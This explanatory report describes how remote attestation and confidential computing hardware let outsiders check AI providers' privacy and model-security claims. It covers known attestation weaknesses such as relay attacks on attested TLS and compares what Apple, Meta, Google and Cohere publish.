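# Checking AI privacy and security claims with hardware: who can do it and what they need

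## What does it mean to check an AI company's privacy or security claim with hardware?

Companies that run large AI models for other people promise not to read or keep what customers type, and they assure customers, investors and governments that nobody can steal the models or tamper with them. Outsiders have mostly had to trust these promises, because the computers belong to the AI company or to a cloud provider (a firm that rents out computers), and whoever controls an ordinary computer can read everything in it. Some newer processors can shield a program from the machine's owner. They can also sign a statement about which program they loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. An outsider who knows how to interpret that statement can use it to check part of what the company promised.

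One privacy claim is "we do not keep your prompts", where a prompt is whatever the user sends to the model. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request, a policy the industry calls zero data retention. The promise covers eligible customers of its API, the interface through which other firms' software calls its models. A footnote excepts images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for manual review and for reports required by US law. Zero data retention never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans, free or paid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Terms also differ between companies and between models. Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use its Fable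 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). So a customer first has to find out which promise, if any, covers their account.

Suppose a hospital has an eligible account. The hospital has a legal claim if OpenAI breaks the promises in their contract, but the contract is not evidence of what the servers do. If a misconfigured logging program wrote prompts to a disk for a month, the hospital would probably never find out, and OpenAI might not notice either.

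An audit certificate is somewhat better, because someone outside the company has looked. The usual one is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines a company's internal controls, such as who can log in to which system and how staff approve changes. For a "Type 2" report, the auditors test whether the controls worked over a period, while a "Type 1" report describes a single date. OpenAI's latest Type 2 report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026 and includes confidentiality and privacy among its criteria, but only customers who log in to the company's trust portal can read it. The hospital still depends on the accounting firm's sampling and judgement, and the report covers only the past. The audited period ended seven weeks before OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that searches related requests for signs of misuse without showing their content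 to staff. The report can therefore contain little, if anything, about how that system works in practice.

OpenAI also encrypts business customers' data on its disks and as it crosses the network, which helps against someone who steals a disk or taps a cable. But an ordinary server has to decrypt the prompt before the model can work on it, and an administrator of the machine can in principle read it then. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* distinguishes this encryption from newer hardware that aims to protect data during processing, even from a provider with full administrator rights over the server.

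A signed hardware report can show the hospital, before it sends anything, that a genuine chip of a known make has loaded a program with a particular fingerprint into a shielded part of its memory. The report covers the machine that is about to handle the request, and it is signed with a key in the chip that no OpenAI employee should be able to use at will. But the fingerprint is only a string of characters, and nobody can tell from it whether the program writes prompts to a disk. To find out, someone has to read the program and then establish that the fingerprint belongs to it. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for this kind of hardware, acknowledges in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software fingerprint becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit or public code. The hospital therefore still needs its contract and its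 auditors, particularly for what happens to the data outside the shielded memory.

For now, most of OpenAI's customers have only the contract and the audit. On November 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial of "Private Inference" with a small group of customers. The product is in alpha, an early test stage, and uses shielded hardware and verifiable controls to isolate customers' data while the model runs, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's product page. Apple had already released a service of this type for its own AI features, and Meta had released one for AI in WhatsApp.

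### Two kinds of claim

The promise about prompts is a claim about data privacy, which concerns who can read or keep what users send and what the model answers. Other claims are about model security. A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and anyone who can alter them can change how it behaves without others noticing. Model security covers both risks, as well as the risk that customers get a different model from the one the company advertised. For example, a cloud service could save money by secretly running a weaker model. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gives this possibility as a reason for wanting checks on rented computers.

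Engineers treat protecting a model and protecting data as two uses of the same mechanism. The standard vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) lists both uses. In the first, a manufacturer wants to run its model on devices it has sold without letting the buyers see inside the model. Its server requests signed evidence about each device's state, and releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only if the device passes. In the second, the holder of health records or payroll data checks a device in the same way before sending it the data.

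Who needs convincing depends on the claim. For data privacy, it is the customer, and the AI company is the party under suspicion. For theft of the weights, it is usually the AI company, which wants assurance about machines that a cloud provider or a customer controls. The company carries out this check for its own benefit, so a government or an investor who asks whether the weights are safe sees the result only if the company shares it. For a swapped model, it is again the customer who needs convincing.

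Neither kind of claim is about whether a model behaves well. Shielded memory protects a harmful model just as effectively as a harmless one.

### The parts of a hardware check

The shielded area is called a secure enclave, or a trusted execution environment (TEE). It can be a small compartment for a few secrets, like the separate part of an iPhone that holds the owner's face data, or as large as a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual mechanism. A memory encryption engine scrambles data before the processor stores them in memory and unscrambles them only when a computation needs them. An attacker who controls the operating system that runs the rest of the machine therefore still can't read the enclave's contents, provided that the hardware works as designed.

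A remote user cannot see whether an enclave exists, so the hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement about which software it loaded in the enclave. The statement identifies the software by its measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. This is a short string computed from the program that changes completely if even one character of the program changes. To check the measurement, the user needs a reference value, which is the measurement the approved software should produce. If the two match, the enclave has loaded the approved software. If they differ, it has loaded something else, which could be an attacker's version or just a recent update.

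All of this depends on the signature, which depends on the root of trust, a secret key in the chip for which the manufacturer has issued a certificate. Anyone who extracts that key can sign false attestations that look exactly like true ones. A customer who relies on attestation instead of the AI company's word must therefore trust the chip maker's engineering. That may well be a good exchange, since a chip maker has less to gain from a hospital's prompts than the AI company does.

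Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among several roles. The prover, which they call the "attester", is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence against reference values and a policy, and the relying party acts on the result. In one of their analogies, a citizen (the prover) shows a birth certificate to the passport office (the verifier), which issues a passport. An immigration officer in another country (the relying party) then accepts the passport without seeing the birth certificate. In the hospital's case, the prover is the server that runs the model, and the relying party is the hospital.

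The verifier could be a program on the hospital's own computers, or a service run by the chip maker, the cloud provider or the AI company. Who runs it matters because Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to fill several roles. If the AI company both supplies the reference value and runs the verifier, the hospital is still largely taking the company's word, even though the result is signed. The Trusted Computing Group adds that the verifier must have something to grant or withhold. Here, the hospital's software would have to refuse to send the prompt after a failed check, because recording the failure in a log that nobody reads protects no one.

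### Where the question comes from

In AI policy, the idea of using hardware this way goes back at least to April 2020, when Brundage and colleagues, a group of 59 contributors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, published their proposals. AI developers had by then issued many statements of ethical principle, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them. The group wanted developers to make "verifiable claims" instead, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. They compared this to air travel, where passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions that support aircraft safety rather than the manufacturer's publicity about it.

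Their chapter on hardware starts from the idea that secure chips can turn privacy and security promises into "scrutable hardware designs". Outsiders can't watch employees to check that they keep a promise not to look at data, but engineers can study an enclave's design and attack it to see whether the restriction holds. The group admitted that researchers had already defeated some enclaves by breaking the assumptions they relied on. They claimed only that an attacker would have to go to relatively extreme lengths.

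They then argued that the distribution of computing power can influence who is able to verify a claim, since verification may itself take a lot of computing. They noted in a footnote that running a model takes less computing than training it, so a checker may not need as many resources as the developer. But some models are too large for a single machine, and a checker may have to run one many times. They cautiously assumed that more computing power helps, and recommended that governments pay for more of it at universities so that people with no financial stake could test industry's claims.

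Computing power seems to be a small obstacle to checking attestations, because a laptop can check a signature in a fraction of a second. It becomes a serious obstacle when the check involves the model. A researcher who suspects that a company has swapped in a weaker model might want to run the promised one and compare the answers, which takes large machines and the model's weights. If the weights are secret, the researcher can't run this check, however much computing power they have.

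The chapter also discusses who gets to see the results of a check. The group was writing about formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a design has a stated property. Engineers had verified only parts of the hardware that AI runs on, so the group wrote that it was important to map which properties had been verified, under what assumptions, and who had access to the evidence. The same point largely applies to attestation, because if only the chip maker and the AI company can see the proof, everyone else still has to trust them.

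Their main complaint was that secure enclaves existed only on general-purpose hardware, while AI work was moving to specialised processors. Small models already ran in enclaves with a tolerable loss of speed and accuracy. In one experiment they cite, a pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes inside an enclave on an ordinary processor and 12.3 minutes outside it, and the final accuracy was 90.8% inside and 92.4% outside. The largest models needed far more computing than ordinary processors could supply. Building enclaves into specialised chips would require investment for every new design, which is expensive when each generation is short-lived and sells in small numbers. The group nevertheless urged industry and academia to work on it, and hoped in particular for a guarantee that a model would never leave a given chip.

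Chip makers have since released confidential GPUs, AI chips that can join a secure enclave and sign evidence about their own state. With these chips, the "digital vault" described in Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) extends across the main processor and the AI chip, and can hold a company's secret language model as well as a customer's data. Newer AI chips also encrypt the traffic between the two processors, so customers no longer have to trust the host machine's operating system, as the Trusted Computing Group explains.

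The group also warns that a claim that can be verified has not necessarily been verified, and better chips do not change this. Google runs an enclave-based service named Private AI Compute. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for the same job, says Google's assurances are difficult to verify because the software is closed-source and there is no binary (the finished program in machine form) for outsiders to inspect. Even if the chips in Google's data centres sign sound attestations, outsiders can learn little from them without something to compare them against.

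Brundage and colleagues added that the burden of demanding proof ought not to fall on consumers, and a hospital's patients are plainly not going to compare hashes. Somebody has to do it for them, and that person may need five things:

- evidence: the attestations, the reference values, and any logs or audit reports that bear on the claim
- code: the source of the software in the enclave, and a way to confirm that it produces the attested measurement
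- computing power: very little to check a signature, a great deal to rerun a large model
- skill: enough knowledge of cryptography, chips and software to interpret the evidence and notice what is missing from it
- permission: the legal right to see the material, test the system and publish the result

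## How does a chip prove what software it is running?

Attestation begins in the factory, where the manufacturer burns a different set of secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing statements and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the chip's public key, so the hospital's software can check a server it has never contacted, as long as it has the manufacturer's own public key. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cloud provider would need the chip maker's help, or the secret itself, to cheat this system.

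The signing key also depends on the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs its security functions. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes how AMD's firmware computes the key from the chip's secret and a version number. If an operator goes back to an old version with a known security flaw, the chip signs with a different key, and the certificate for that key identifies the old version. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate key, which it creates each time an enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

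### Measuring each layer of software

A server loads its software in layers, starting with firmware and going on to the operating system and the program that runs the model. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, and the result goes into a running measurement:

`m_i = H(m_(i-1) || H(component_i))`

Here H is the hash function, || joins two strings end to end, component_i is the i-th piece of software to load, and m_i is the measurement after that piece. The chain starts from a fixed value, m_0. Each piece is hashed before it is given control, so a malicious piece is recorded before it can run. Once running, it can add entries to the record but can't remove its own.

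As a toy example, suppose fingerprints are numbers from 0 to 96 and the server combines them by the rule `m_i = (7 × m_(i-1) + h_i) mod 97`, where h_i is the fingerprint of component i and "mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. The approved configuration file contains the line `log_prompts = false`. If someone at the AI company changes `false` to `true`, the file's fingerprint changes from 30 to 63.

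| Component | Approved fingerprint | Approved measurement | Fingerprint after the change | Measurement after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Operating system | 45 | 32 | 45 | 32 |
| Configuration file | 30 | 60 | 63 | 93 |
| Model server program | 81 | 16 | 81 | 53 |

The hospital's software has 16 as its reference value. It receives 53, closes the connection and never sends the prompt.

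An attacker can easily cheat the toy rule by also replacing the model server program with one whose fingerprint is 44, which brings the final measurement back to 16. Real systems use hashes of 256 bits or more, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a replacement.

The example also assumes that the engineers included the configuration file in the chain. If they had left it out, the measurement would not have changed. There was a similar gap in Contrast, a product from the German company Edgeless Systems for running cloud software in enclaves. In August 2026 the company published a critical advisory titled "Generated policies don't detect all image substitutions", where an image is a packaged program. One of its engineers had found the flaw, and two of the researchers behind *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* had found it independently.

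Measurements of this kind describe what the server loaded and can miss what happens afterwards. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could change the code after the hospital has checked the hash. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of this problem. Many cloud services use Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, and its administrators can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine with one standard command. One remedy is to remove remote login from the approved software. ENCLAVEX instead measures the AI program while it runs and gives decryption keys only to that program, so an administrator who gets into the virtual machine doesn't get the keys.

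### The signed report and the client's checks

When the hospital's software connects, it sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The enclave has already created a key pair for encrypted connections, with public half pk. The chip then signs the final measurement m_n together with three other items:

`signature = Sign_K(m_n || nonce || H(pk) || v)`

K is the chip's signing key and v is the firmware version. Each field is there because of a particular attack:

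- The measurement m_n prevents substitution, in which the operator runs a different program from the approved one.
- The nonce prevents replay, in which the operator records a good report, alters the machine and shows the old report to new customers.
- The hash of the connection key, H(pk), is meant to prevent relaying, in which an attacker's machine accepts the connection and passes on a report from an honest enclave elsewhere.
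- The firmware version v prevents rollback to a version with known holes.

On real chips, the nonce and the key hash usually share one free field. Sardar and colleagues note that AMD's firmware signs whatever the software in the enclave puts there, without interpreting it. A valid signature therefore shows that the enclave supplied a particular public key, but not that the matching private key exists only inside the enclave or that the software generated it from good random numbers.

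With AMD's SEV-SNP, a security processor on the chip signs the report. With Intel's TDX, the virtual machine first gets an unsigned report from a protected module and passes it to the Quoting Enclave, a small separate enclave on the same host. The Quoting Enclave signs the report with an attestation key, which is certified with a longer-lived key that Intel has certified.

The hospital's software, or a verifier it trusts, then checks the report. It follows the certificates from the signing key up to the manufacturer and checks that none has been revoked. It confirms that the nonce is its own, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the hash of the connection key matches the key used at the other end of the connection. Finally, it compares the measurement with the reference value, which the hospital can compute itself if the software has a reproducible build. Trask and colleagues add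 that only the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, which are the processor's own firmware, because that code is secret. But every customer of the chip gets the same firmware, so an operator can't use it to single out one hospital.

If every check succeeds, the software encrypts the prompt with pk and sends it. This takes little time. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that, in tests on a rented Intel TDX machine, an extra check of 5.2 milliseconds added 36% to the ordinary verification time, which was therefore about 14 milliseconds. That excludes the time the server takes to produce and send the report.

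The checking software can be a weak point, because it has to read complicated files that an attacker may have written. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) warn that existing verifiers use a separate plug-in for each type of chip, and that a bug in one can compromise the checks for all of them. In their design, the server names the checking program for its own type of report, and the verifier runs that program in a sandbox that limits the damage it can do. To stop a server from choosing a program that approves everything, the verifier also hashes the checking program and compares the hash with a reference value, as it would for any other software.

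### Adding an AI chip

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so a report about the main processor covers only part of the machine. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 have a confidential mode in which the GPU can join a virtual machine protected by TDX or SEV-SNP. In the procedure Schambach and colleagues describe, the virtual machine and the GPU first agree on a shared key for encrypting the traffic between them. Software in the virtual machine then sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns its own report, signed with an attestation key that it creates each time it starts. A permanent identity key in the chip certifies the attestation key.

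The verifier checks these certificates and queries an NVIDIA service for any that have been revoked. It then reads the GPU's driver and built-in firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them one by one with the measurements in the report. NVIDIA supplies the GPU's identity, the revocation list and the reference values, so the hospital must trust a second chip maker.

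The hospital also needs to know that the two reports belong together. Otherwise a dishonest operator could show a true report from a processor in one rack and a true report from a confidential GPU in another, then run the hospital's prompts on a third, unprotected GPU. To prevent this, software inside the processor's enclave can check the GPU and refuse to load the model if the check fails. The processor's report includes that software's measurement, so the hospital can infer that the check took place. *OpenPcc* goes further and has an outside verifier combine the evidence from an Intel TDX processor and an H100 into one signed token, which also contains the server's public key. The client checks the signature, contents and key before encrypting its request.

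When a model runs on many GPUs, each GPU signs its own report. The verifier has to check that no report is missing, since one unprotected GPU would leave part of the computation exposed. The GPUs also exchange intermediate results, and unless this data is encrypted, the hospital has to trust the links and switches that carry it. If the model is spread over several servers, the software on the first has to check the others before sending them any data.

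A busy service also has many copies of the model, and a gateway chooses one for each request. OpenPcc's gateway stores signed tokens and reuses them, so the servers don't have to produce a new report for every request. The gateway can't read the prompts, because the client encrypts them for the chosen server. But a stored token is older than a fresh answer to the client's own nonce, so the hospital has to decide how old a report it will accept.

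### What the protection costs

Published figures for the slowdown vary widely. Schambach and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model with 8 billion parameters, on one NVIDIA H200 GPU in a server with Intel Xeon 6900-series processors. They compared its performance in a TDX virtual machine, with the GPU in confidential mode, to its performance on the same equipment without protection. The throughput overhead was 62.8% when the server handled one request at a time and 35.0% when it handled batches of 64. The first token (a word or part of a word) took 38.3% longer to arrive for the shortest prompts, of 32 tokens, and 11.2% longer for prompts of 1,024. The paper's description of its overhead as negligible refers only to the extra software that ENCLAVEX adds on top of a confidential virtual machine.

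Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5% on a single H100 on Google Cloud. They take that number from a 2023 source, so the H200 measurements are better evidence of the overhead on a current system. Still, an 8-billion-parameter model is tiny compared with the leading companies' models. Part of the overhead comes from encrypting traffic between the processor and the GPU, which probably matters less when the GPU has more work to do on each piece of data. That would fit the lower overhead at larger batch sizes, but a company can't use it to predict the overhead for a model that fills many GPUs.

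Attestation itself adds much less overhead. OpenPcc measures the overhead of its own checks separately from that of the protected hardware, using Llama-3 8B on an H100. The checks add a single-digit percentage of the time the GPU needs for one pass through the model to each request. With stored tokens, attestation adds a few milliseconds per request.

### A true report from the wrong machine

The hash of the connection key protects less than its designers had hoped. Most private internet connections use TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. They open with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on encryption keys and the server normally proves its identity with a certificate. "Attested TLS" adds a hardware report. Intel's *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) already warned that an attacker's machine could pass off another machine's report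 as its own unless the report was tied to the connection.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) summarised a report in The Register that attested connections could reach the wrong machine. The brief combines two separate findings that Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden made with different co-authors.

One is about diverting a connection to the wrong machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed Intel's protocol and a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), both of which send the hardware report in place of the usual certificate. The client therefore learns which software a machine runs but not whose machine it is. An attacker who has obtained the attestation key of a single machine, anywhere in the world, can sign a report with the approved measurement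 and redirect the hospital's connection to that machine. The attacker also needs control of the network, according to the IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), which adds that physical attacks such as TEE.fail have since put diversion into practice.

The seven failed methods in the press reports come from the other finding, about relaying. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) report it in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, a paper accepted for the ESORICS security conference. They started from a version of the protocol in which diversion no longer worked. They modelled it in ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for attacks, and tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection.

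| What the signed report contains | Who uses it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce, a random number from the handshake | Meta's AI, as of July 2026 |
| A separate nonce for attestation | |
| An "early exporter", a value computed from the client's first message | |
| The server's public key | |
| The attestation nonce and the early exporter | |
| The attestation nonce and the server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a prototype of the Confidential Computing Consortium, Meta's updated specification |
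| A nonce, the server's public key and the early exporter | An earlier version of the IETF proposal |

None of the seven prevented a relay. If the report contains only a nonce, an attacker can forward the hospital's nonce to a genuine enclave and return the enclave's report to the hospital, which then sends its prompt to the attacker. Including the server's public key in the report prevents this, unless the attacker has the matching private key.

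Choosing better fields would probably not have helped. TLS computes the key for the actual data from a record of the handshake, up to and including the server's last message. The report travels inside that handshake, so the chip must sign it before the data key exists. The report can at most refer to an earlier key, which protects handshake messages, not prompts.

NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI in enclaves. The flaw affected all versions from 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel chips, and no patch existed when the entry appeared on March 26, 2026. To exploit it, an attacker must first extract the connection's private key, through physical access to the server or a leak in the processor. Sardar and colleagues add bad random numbers as another way to get the key. Some AMD Zen 5 processors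 could return numbers that were not random enough while signalling success, although the researchers don't claim that this broke any particular attested connection.

The researchers give the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, higher than several well-known attacks on the chips themselves, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in the field. The ranking is somewhat misleading, because the attacker may have to attack the chip to get the private key that this flaw requires. How much the flaw matters depends on whom the hospital fears. An outside criminal would find the conditions hard to meet. The AI company or its cloud provider could meet them much more easily, because they control the network and have physical access to the servers, and these are the parties that attestation is supposed to check. The researchers withheld their exploit code and took no data from real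 systems.

Several developers have changed their systems. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its prototype on July 22, 2026, and the IETF proposal was withdrawn a day later. Privasys, another maker of enclave software, moved to a different method on September 4. That month Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's AI vulnerable. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, which acknowledges the finding, identifies the Meta system as Private Processing, the service behind AI features in WhatsApp. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) describes a separate database entry that followed for Contrast. Older versions of Contrast accepted any valid report with the right measurements, whichever machine it came from.

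Sardar recommends attesting after the handshake. The two computers first set up an ordinary TLS connection, with the usual certificate. The client then asks for a hardware report inside that connection. By then the data key exists, so the report can be tied to it. The IETF has set up a working group on attested TLS, and its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for formal analysis while the standard is being written. Sardar (2026), who argued for creating the group, says this is a first for the IETF.

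The group has yet to deliver its standard, and its members disagree about the method. In August, Reddy, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) were still revising a rival proposal, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, which keeps a report in the handshake and adds later ones. Sardar and colleagues reply that the later reports make the early one unnecessary. But attesting later has its own problem. According to the IETF's *SEAT* minutes, Paul Wouters warned that an application might start using the connection before the attestation result comes back. The hospital's software would have to hold the prompt until then, and a proof about the protocol can't guarantee that the software was written to do so.

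Tying the report to the connection does not prevent diversion if the attacker can forge the report. The client also needs to know whose machine it has reached. AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies them, and Intel has proposed certificates in which owners list their machines. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does something similar for several makers' chips. The owner signs the unique number of each processor, and the client compares it with the number in the attestation evidence. A report forged with a stolen key fails because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from, whose number the owner has not signed. But Sakurai assumes that attackers can't physically reach the owner's machines. A hospital that distrusts the AI company therefore gains little if the company certifies its own servers. It gains more if a separate cloud provider houses and certifies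 them.

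## What must be published before an attestation means anything to an outsider?

After every check on the chip, the report and the connection has succeeded, the hospital still knows the program only by its measurement, typically a string of 64 or 96 characters. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that if the code is secret, the report shows only that something with that measurement is running. For everything else, the hospital has to trust whoever supplied the reference value.

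Computer makers ran into the same problem more than twenty years ago. The Trusted Computing Group, formed in 2003, standardised the TPM, a security chip that records what a computer loads as it starts, and manufacturers put it in millions of laptops and servers. The blog Unmitigated Risk says the chip had limited impact because nobody built a way to distribute the correct values and keep them up to date. It says few vendors publish measurements even now, and cites a December 2025 survey by the research firm IDC in which 84% of respondents named checking attestations as their top challenge.

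### From source code to a refused connection

An enclave could run a program that sends a copy of every prompt to the company's own archive, and its attestation would still be valid. Public source code makes such copying hard to hide, even if the program copies prompts from only one customer's account.

A company can publish the finished program, called the binary, instead of the source code. Outsiders can then compute the measurement themselves, as Imamura notes, so they know which file the server loaded. But a binary consists of machine instructions, without the programmers' comments or most of the names they gave to parts of the code, so reading it requires a specialist and takes far longer than reading the source.

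If a company publishes only source code, it could add a line to that code before compiling and running it. The measurement would then differ from the one outsiders get by compiling the published code. With most software, this mismatch doesn't prove that the company changed the code, because builds from the same source don't match either. Compilers often write the time or a folder name into the program, and a library may have changed since the last build. In a reproducible build, the developers remove these differences and fix the exact version of every tool and library. Anyone who compiles the same source then gets an identical program, so the company has to explain any mismatch.

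The small company sol pbc builds its enclave software from a public recipe that fixes every input by its hash, according to jer and extro's *confidential processing* (2026). They admit that nobody outside the company had rebuilt the software by November 18, 2026. Until somebody does, the hospital has only the company's word that the recipe works. The public registry *Is private inference real yet?* re-checks several providers' attestations every day, but its automated tests don't yet cover reproducible builds.

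A successful rebuild gives the hospital a reference value for one version of one component, but a server loads many components, and they change often. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes weekly releases of the base image for its enclaves. Someone has to maintain the list of approved values and get it to every client. If the hospital's software downloads the list from the AI company, the company can build a special version that copies prompts, add that version's measurement to the list, and send the altered list only to the hospital.

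sol pbc instead compiles the list into the open-source program on the user's own computer, so it can't change the list without visibly releasing a new version. This makes updates slower. In November 2026 the company introduced a new server image to fix two security flaws, but it kept the old image in service while users updated. Even a user with the latest version could reach either one.

A transparency log lets a company update its software often without being able to secretly give one customer a different version. The company publishes the measurement of every release in the log, and the customer's software accepts only measurements that come with proof that they were logged. To send a customer to a doctored server, the company would have to list the doctored version publicly.

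Many logs keep their entries in a hash tree. If the log holds four releases with hashes a, b, c and d, its operator publishes a single value, the root:

`root = H( H(a || b) || H(c || d) )`

To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies d and H(a || b). The hospital's software computes H(c || d), combines it with H(a || b) and compares the result with the root. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. A similar short proof shows that a newer root still includes all the old entries, so the operator can't delete or alter one unnoticed. A dishonest operator could still keep two trees and show one only to the hospital. Outsiders can catch this by comparing the roots they received, which is a good reason to have separate organisations watch the log.

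A log doesn't stop a company from releasing a bad version, and a logged measurement doesn't show what a program does until someone can inspect the program itself. In *Private Cloud Compute*, its 2024 description of the service, Apple promises to publish software within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant updates become available, if sooner. Devices could therefore rely on a version for up to three months before outsiders can examine it. *Is private inference real yet?* describes a stricter client, built for an AI agent called Hermes. When the provider Near AI changes its software, this client won't connect until someone has reviewed the change and updated the client's list.

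The log helps only if the hospital's software refuses to send the prompt after a failed check. A green badge on a website can't block the prompt. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns that the attestation details in the company's own web app are for information only, because nothing ties them to the customer's actual connection. The checking program also needs scrutiny, because Apple and Meta write and update the software that checks their servers. Either company could in principle send one person an update that accepts any measurement. This would be riskier than changing a server, because it would leave a copy of the altered program on that person's device.

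Apple and Meta also route requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address, so neither company can easily steer a chosen person to a doctored server. Cohere's *Security Model* describes dedicated servers for each customer. Cohere therefore always knows which server handles each customer's prompts, so its customers depend more heavily on the log.

### What four services publish

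By their own accounts, Apple, Meta, Google and Cohere publish very different amounts. Google's *Private AI Compute technical brief*, from November 2025, is the oldest of these accounts, so the company may have published more since.

| Service | Available to outsiders | Promised | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Software images, log, research environment, source code for selected components, bounty | Images and research tools for the servers in Google Cloud | The rest of the source code |
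| Meta Private Processing for WhatsApp | Log kept by Cloudflare, reports that users can export, bounty | Binaries for "eligible researchers" | Models and system prompts |
| Google Private AI Compute | Instructions for a public ledger, an outside security review | More transparency and attestation | Source code and binaries |
| Cohere Model Vault, encrypted version | Signed lists of approved measurements, log, checking program for customers | Source code for the full serving software, which Cohere's documentation describes as already open | Some firmware from the chip makers and the cloud provider |

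Apple gives outsiders the most to work with. In October 2024 it released the tools described in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Anyone with a recent Mac with 16 GB of memory can download the binaries for each release, check that the log is consistent, and run the server software in a virtual machine with demonstration models. The published source code includes the program that builds and checks attestations and the one that filters what servers may log. At the time, Apple offered up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover. Apple (2026) also publishes an Ernst & Young report, covering the year to April 30, 2026, on its controls over how it prepares the servers.

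In Apple's own data centres, however, Apple makes the chips and the server software, as well as the user's device. A user who distrusts Apple can read the binaries, but has no independent chip maker to vouch for the server that runs them. This changes somewhat with the Google Cloud servers that Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026, where attestation relies on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data. Google Cloud says the software running the host machines is open source. Apple said it would publish all the binaries for this version and let researchers test live servers, but would phase in the full protections over the summer.

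Meta's system depends more on a third party. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promised that phones would check measurements against a "third-party ledger". According to a footnote in the later white paper, this ledger is a simple log without a hash tree, maintained by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare signs each entry together with a timestamp and a sequence number. A deleted entry would leave a gap in the numbers, but if Cloudflare replaced an old entry, only someone who had kept a copy of the original would notice.

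WhatsApp users can turn on and export reports that contain the server's attestation and Cloudflare's signature, timestamp and entry number. A researcher who receives a report can check whether the public log contains the same entry, and so whether that user's phone accepted software that nobody else saw. The reports are off by default, so probably few people have one.

Members of the public can't download Meta's binaries because access is restricted to eligible researchers. Meta's images were not reproducible when Trail of Bits reviewed them for *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026). Meta also keeps secret its models and system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the log contains hashes of the prompts. Outsiders can therefore see that Meta changed its instructions but not what the new ones are. The instructions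 matter because the model can write web search queries, which leave the enclave unencrypted, and the instructions could influence how much of a user's message those queries include.

Google has relied mainly on outside reviewers. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, read the source code of the server that receives requests and examined how the transparency log matches entries to binaries. Google calls the outside validation a "foundational step" and promises mechanisms for deeper independent checks. Google's servers also require software to be signed, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), but a signature shows only that someone approved a program, not what the program does. If OpenPcc is right that outsiders have no binary to inspect, they can't connect the log's entries to anything they have read.

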